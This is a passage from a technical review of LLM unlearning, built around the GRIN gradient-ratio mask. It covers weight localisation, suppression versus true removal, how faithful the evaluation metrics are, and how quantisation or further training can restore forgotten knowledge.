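| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
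| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the model stopped giving the forgotten answer in the original format but still chose it most of the time from a list. Training the lookup layers prevented this. The advantage over training everything is less clear. The list had four sports, so a model that knew nothing would be right about 25% of the time, and a score of 11.0% suggests the model was avoiding the correct answer. Training all the feed-forward layers came closest to 25%, but training the lookup layers preserved slightly more general knowledge.

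The failure of the random components seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, whose random regions worked well. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and full training, but gave the random components the rate that suited causal tracing. Lee and colleagues gave their random regions a much higher rate than the selected ones. A random region may work only with larger steps.

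In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained models to give the wrong sports for individual athletes, retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts when causal tracing had chosen the weights, but only about 20% when fact lookup had. Training all the weights or random components was competitive with fact lookup. Compared with no selection, causal tracing made the forgetting less durable, and fact lookup made it only modestly more durable.

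Like the output-tracing methods, GRIN's score does not distinguish weights that supply a fact from weights that help to express it. It measures only how much a weight affects the loss on an answer, so it could also favour the later stage, and the weights it selected on TOFU showed no preference for early layers. Finding the lookup layers also took much manual analysis, and the probes worked only because there were three possible sports, a short list of answers that someone removing a newspaper's articles would not have.

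### Knowledge that shares its weights

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate where knowledge is stored from how durably it is removed. Lee and colleagues show that changing any of many different sets of weights can stop a model from giving an answer, with about the same damage to its other answers. LACUNA and the experiments on athletes suggest that changing some of those sets leaves the fact easier to recover. Knowing where the fact is actually stored may therefore help most with durability, which GRIN's experiments don't measure.

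Choosing the right weights can matter only if the memories are stored in particular weights. Both Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues ensured this by blocking changes to all the other weights. In ordinary training, each update can change every weight a little. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a normally trained model may not store its memories in one place. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to particular weights from the start.

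Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much such separation helps. They trained six language models of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to be forgotten. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During the separated part of training, articles on biology changed only the reserved weights, and the model processed some of the other articles with those weights switched off. The share of training done this way ranged from 0 to 100% across the six models.

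The more separated training a model had, the less its internal representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the reserved weights. They compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent, a version of Grad-Diff that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage to retained knowledge as the ordinary model. The improvement with RMU was similar. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on the retain set, the ordinary model had only about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated ones, and the error ranges overlapped.

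None of the three methods used a mask based on where the knowledge was stored, so the improvement came from the models. This suggests that a mask's success depends on how far training has already separated the two kinds of knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training method may have changed more about the models than the overlap. The method also put biology knowledge into fewer weights, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of less overlap from the benefit of using fewer weights.

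### Testing GRIN's score on LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues did not test the gradient-ratio score, but their models would suit it well because LACUNA and GRIN both work with single weights. The simplest test, which needs no unlearning, is to score every eligible weight and calculate the AUC of the scores against the true location. The forget gradient alone and WAGLE's score could be tested the same way.

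It would be important to use the scores themselves for this, rather than the changes that GRIN makes. Suppose a mask covers a share $a$ of the true weights and a share $b$ of the others, and that all the selected weights change equally. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The true location is 15% of the eligible weights. With a perfect ranking, a 20% mask would include all of that 15% and about 6% of the other weights, for an AUC of 0.97. An 80% mask would also include all of it, but with about 76% of the others, for an AUC of only 0.62. GRIN could therefore look imprecise on LACUNA just because its mask was large.

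The gradient ratio might also do worse than chance. Training lowered the loss on the forget set by changing the weights in the true location, so the forget gradients of those weights may have become small. Text about the retained people never changed those weights, so their retain gradients may be larger. The reverse would apply to weights that store the retained people. For example, a weight in the true location might have a forget gradient of 0.01 and a retain gradient of 0.1, which gives a plain ratio of 0.1. A weight that stores a retained person's details might have these values swapped, which gives a ratio of 10. GRIN would then select the weights it is meant to protect. Real training stops before the gradients settle in this way, and ordinary text also changed all of these weights, so only an experiment can show whether the problem occurs.

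A second stage would test whether the choice of weights affects the result. The experimenter would run Grad-Diff on the true 15% of the weights, the 15% with the highest gradient ratios, a random 15%, and all the weights. Each version would need its own learning rate, because the learning rate seems to have strongly affected the results for random regions in earlier work. The experimenter would then compare the versions at equal forgetting, on both utility and the resurfacing test. If the true weights leaked less than the random ones but the weights GRIN selected did not, the gradient-ratio score would be at fault. If the true and random weights did equally well on every measure, even a perfect score would help GRIN little on these models.

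## Whether the information is removed or only withheld

If a model refuses to say which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, unlearning may have destroyed whatever linked her to historical fiction, or it may have left the link in place and trained the model to refuse. ROUGE and keyword accuracy measure only the text the model produces, so they can't distinguish these cases. The difference can show up when someone changes the prompt, compresses the weights or trains the model a little further.

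### Which uses need removal

Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while keeping harmful knowledge out of a model's answers may only require suppression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, instead think harmful knowledge requires true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a retrained model. For personal data they ask that unlearning at least weaken the internal representation, and for copyrighted text they consider suppression enough.

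Whether suppressing harmful knowledge is enough seems to depend on what access attackers have to the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, suppression may work reasonably well because attackers can only send prompts. If the weights are public, as Zephyr-7B-Beta's are, anyone can fine-tune the model to try to recover the knowledge. Deletion requests are different, since a person may object to the model storing their data at all, even if it never outputs that data. Benchmarks can't determine whether a regulator would accept a model that merely refuses, because that is a legal question.

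Sometimes the developer only wants the model to refuse politely. An assistant that declines abusive requests, as in the SafePKU experiments, doesn't need to lose its knowledge of insults.

Anjarlekar and Pombra present TOFU as a test of removing copyrighted content, so suppression would be enough by Shankar and colleagues' standard. But they also cite the right to be forgotten as a reason for GRIN, and that right may require more than suppression.

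### GRIN's less quoted scores

Anjarlekar and Pombra mostly quote ROUGE and keyword accuracy when they discuss forgetting on TOFU, but their tables also include keyword confidence and one minus the truth ratio. The first three columns below cover the 10% of authors to be forgotten, where lower scores are meant to indicate more forgetting.

| Model | Keyword accuracy | Keyword confidence | One minus truth ratio | Retain ROUGE |
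|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.404 | 0.982 |
| PO, all weights | 0.027 | 0.921 | 0.368 | 0.908 |
| PO, GRIN | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.374 | 0.956 |
| NPO, all weights | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.147 | 0.465 |
| NPO, GRIN | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

With PO, GRIN's model states almost none of the key facts but still gives them an average probability of about 95%. This is possible because testers normally compute such probabilities by feeding the model the true answer and recording the probability of each word given the words before it. In the Carmen example, the model would already have been given "predominantly writes in the genre of" when the tester measures the probability of "Historical Fiction". When generating its own answer, the model would start a refusal and never reach that point.

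The truth ratio hardly moves for a similar reason. Suppose refusals take a share $r$ of the probability at the first word, and nothing else changes. The probability of every other answer, right or wrong, is then multiplied by $1-r$, and the truth ratio becomes

$$R' = R\,(1-r)^{1/|\hat a|-1/|\tilde a|}$$

where $|\hat a|$ and $|\tilde a|$ are the lengths of the wrong and right answers. If the lengths are equal, the ratio stays exactly the same, even if the model refuses 99% of the time. In GRIN's results, the right answer goes from roughly 1.7 times as probable as the wrong ones to 1.6 times. A large fall in keyword accuracy with hardly any change in the other two scores is what we would expect from a learned refusal.

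Even a retrained model might have fairly high keyword confidence, because some keywords may be easy to guess, such as an author's name that also appears in the question. Anjarlekar and Pombra don't report that baseline, but it is unlikely to be near 0.95. In the PERMU experiments on the same kind of model, the retrained model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of only 15%.

Anjarlekar and Pombra treat keyword confidence as a sign of knowledge when they cite a retain-set score of 0.974 as a strength of the gradient-ratio mask. The same model scored 0.956 on the forget set, so by that standard it also kept most of what it was supposed to forget.

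The mask may even have made removal slightly worse. At all three forget-set sizes, PO lowered keyword confidence more when it trained all the weights than when it used GRIN. The scores were 0.78 without GRIN and 0.91 with it for 1% of the authors, 0.91 and 0.953 for 5%, and 0.921 and 0.948 for 10%. The model trained with GRIN therefore refused about as reliably but kept more of the answers.

With NPO, GRIN's keyword confidence falls to 0.47. This looks more like removal, but it reduces utility much more. Keyword confidence on the retained authors, for example, drops from 0.97 to 0.80. Much of the knowledge may also be intact despite the average of 0.47. If Anjarlekar and Pombra average the losses before converting them to a probability, a model could score 0.47 by giving 80% of the keywords their original probability and the other 20% a probability of about 0.03.

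### What the standard measures can detect

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on data that included the TOFU authors to be forgotten and 30 on data that did not, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They call this faithfulness, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also stored several hundred unlearned models at 4-bit precision or trained them again on the forget set, then checked whether each measure's result held.

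Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), who are not the Lee group behind the localisation experiments, repeated the exercise with 150 unlearned models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They changed the formulas to penalise unexpected falls in a score as well as rises, because broken text can lower ROUGE without a loss of knowledge. In the table, a score of 1 for 4-bit storage means that the measure stayed stable, and a score of 1 for relearning means that the unlearned model's score recovered no faster than a retrained model's.

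| Measure | Faithfulness, Dorna | 4-bit storage, Dorna | Relearning, Dorna | Relearning, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The GRIN paper relies heavily on ROUGE, which is among the weaker measures here. The truth ratio was the best at detecting knowledge, so its small change under PO deserves more attention than the paper gives it. But a good truth ratio doesn't show that forgetting will last, since the measure did badly under relearning. Neither audit included Anjarlekar and Pombra's keyword measures.

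Lee and colleagues propose a measure based on internal activations. They insert a retrained model's activations at one layer into the original model and record how far the log-probability of the true answer falls. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations. If the first swap lowers the log-probability by 4 and the second lowers it by 1, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. Averaged over the relevant layers, this score reached 0.97 for faithfulness and 0.90 for relearning. It requires a retrained model, so a developer handling a real deletion request usually couldn't compute it.

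Dorna and colleagues also compared unlearning methods on TOFU, giving each method 27 tuning attempts. Their combined forgetting score is 0 for the original model and 0.31 for the retrained one. Plain training on refusals reached only 0.08, so it again left most of the knowledge in place. NPO reached 0.52, overshooting the retrained model, but kept 99% of the original utility on their scale. This suggests that the heavy utility losses in GRIN's NPO runs are not inevitable.

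Dorna and colleagues accept an earlier criticism that the popular benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They point out that TOFU tests models on the same questions it trained them on, which can inflate scores, and they switched to paraphrased questions. They also replaced TOFU's original Llama-2 model because users had reported poor quality and tokenization problems. GRIN's TOFU results use that Llama-2 model.

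WMDP has a similar weakness. A model that scores 26% on its four-option questions may have lost its knowledge of cyberattacks or may just fail to use it in this format. Shankar and colleagues conclude that TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (the benchmark of news and books) measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

### Storing the weights at low precision

Developers often quantise a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group behind NPO) were the first to show that this can undo unlearning. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models unlearn news articles and Harry Potter books, with several ways of protecting utility. Models with such protection retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

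The table gives their scores for reproducing the Harry Potter text word for word. A lower score means less memorisation.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Grad-Diff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Grad-Diff ended up close to the retrained model on this measure, but its score for answering questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7, above the retrained model's 24.1 at 4 bits. On the news articles, simple rounding gave much the same results as two more sophisticated methods.

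Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the rounding step. Rounding to $N$ bits stores each weight as a multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the step is 0.0075 at 4 bits and about 0.0005 at 8 bits. Unlearning usually changes weights by very little, to protect utility, so at 4 bits many of them round to the same value as before.

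This explanation is incomplete. *QUAIL* (2026) observes that a change of less than half a step will probably disappear, but some weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere between two boundaries, a change of $\delta$ crosses one with probability $\delta/\Delta$ and then moves the stored value by one full step, $\Delta$. The average stored change is still $\delta$. Rounding therefore concentrates a small update in a few weights and adds noise, which is not quite the same as deleting the update.

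The noise may cause some of the damage. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) shows that standard unlearning can leave the model in a narrow region of good forgetting, so a small disturbance can push it out. With the paper's method, which looks for a broader region, the model recovers less of the forgotten knowledge when quantized to 4 bits.

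Other recent methods also hold up better under quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit storage reduced utility somewhat. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose by 9 points at 4 bits but stayed below the retrained model's level. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA as a remedy.

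The original finding also depends on the benchmark. On TOFU, Dorna and colleagues saw no general rise in ROUGE after 4-bit storage. The 83% figure therefore applies to particular methods and datasets, and quantisation may restore less with others.

### A little further training

Training an unlearned model on the forget set again is a harsher test. Even a model that never knew the facts can learn them this way, so the unlearned model's learning speed should be compared with that of a model retrained without the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on Llama-2 and TOFU, the same combination used to test GRIN. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training all recovered the forgotten answers quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining.

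Facts can also return when the new training data do not contain them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) credits Hu and colleagues (2025) with discovering this effect, known as benign relearning, and Deeb and Roger (2024) with showing that training on part of a forget set restores facts from the rest. *BLUR* (2025) found some recovery with all of its benign datasets, and more when they overlapped with the forgotten material. The overlap may not have to be in subject matter, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure is an important cause. TOFU's questions have very similar structures, so ordinary training on questions about other authors could bring back some answers.

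One proposed explanation is that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in the model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports this finding and introduces a method that targets the minor directions. The paper reports less recovery on WMDP-Cyber and two other datasets.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) offers stronger evidence that durable forgetting is possible. Its method was applied for 400 steps, and accuracy on the forgotten facts was then 3% after further training on either unrelated data or the retain set. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on some of the forgotten topics and tested it on three others, where accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. However, these results cover only one method, on its own benchmark. *BLADE* (August 2026) reports that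 both its method and a recent competing method performed worse after a single epoch of training on TOFU's forget set.

### What to expect from GRIN

Anjarlekar and Pombra cite the quantisation paper as evidence that existing methods forget incompletely, but they report no quantisation or relearning tests of GRIN, so what follows is prediction.

At GRIN's highest learning rate, 0.00005, a weight that moves back and forth at random for 500 steps typically ends up about 0.001 from where it started. With the 4-bit step of 0.0075 from above, about 15% of such weights would round to a new value. If the mask selects 20% of the weights, only 3% of the model's weights would differ from the rounded original. At 8 bits, nearly all the selected weights would differ. Combining a small mask with small updates therefore works poorly for 4-bit storage.

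The mask could help if it allowed larger updates. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training only the modules with the largest forget gradients, at learning rates of 0.00005 to 0.0002. With NPO, the word-for-word score on the Harry Potter text then stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding, compared with 66 without this approach. The score for knowledge of the retained material fell from 53 to 43 at the same precision. With Grad-Diff, the larger updates reduced the model's scores almost to zero on two general tests, one of truthfulness and one of factual knowledge. *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports that concentrating larger updates in selected layers pushes more weights across 4-bit boundaries. GRIN's selected weights are scattered, but moving each one further should also push more of them across these boundaries.

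GRIN's noise might survive rounding even when its fine-tuning does not. With the same 4-bit step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would change the stored value of about 70% of the weights that receive it, compared with about 11% for 0.001 and about 1% for 0.0001. The published noise settings are ambiguous, so it's hard to say which case applies.

Large noise would at least prevent the model from rounding back to its original weights. But rounding could still undo the forgetting while leaving the noise in place. With PO, the noise hardly changed keyword confidence, so it apparently erased very little. If rounding weakened the learned refusal, the model would probably still contain the answers.

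Relearning should be easy after PO, because further training only has to undo the refusal. The mask doesn't prevent this, since whoever retrains the model can change every weight, including those GRIN froze. The outcome is harder to predict for GRIN with NPO. Forgetting could last longer if the mask selects the weights that store the facts, as it did for email addresses when LACUNA's oracle changed the true locations. If the mask misses those weights, retraining could quickly recover the answers from the frozen ones. Noise large enough to damage the stored facts might slow recovery, though the noise-based method built to delay relearning failed to do so on Stable Diffusion.

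These predictions would be easy to check. An experimenter could store GRIN's model, a model with all weights trained and a retrained model at 4 bits each. They could then fine-tune full-precision copies on ten of the twenty forgotten authors and test them on the other ten. The authors are invented separately, so learning about one shouldn't teach a model much about another. If GRIN's model recovered facts about the other ten and the retrained model did not, those facts must have been in GRIN's weights before the fine-tuning.
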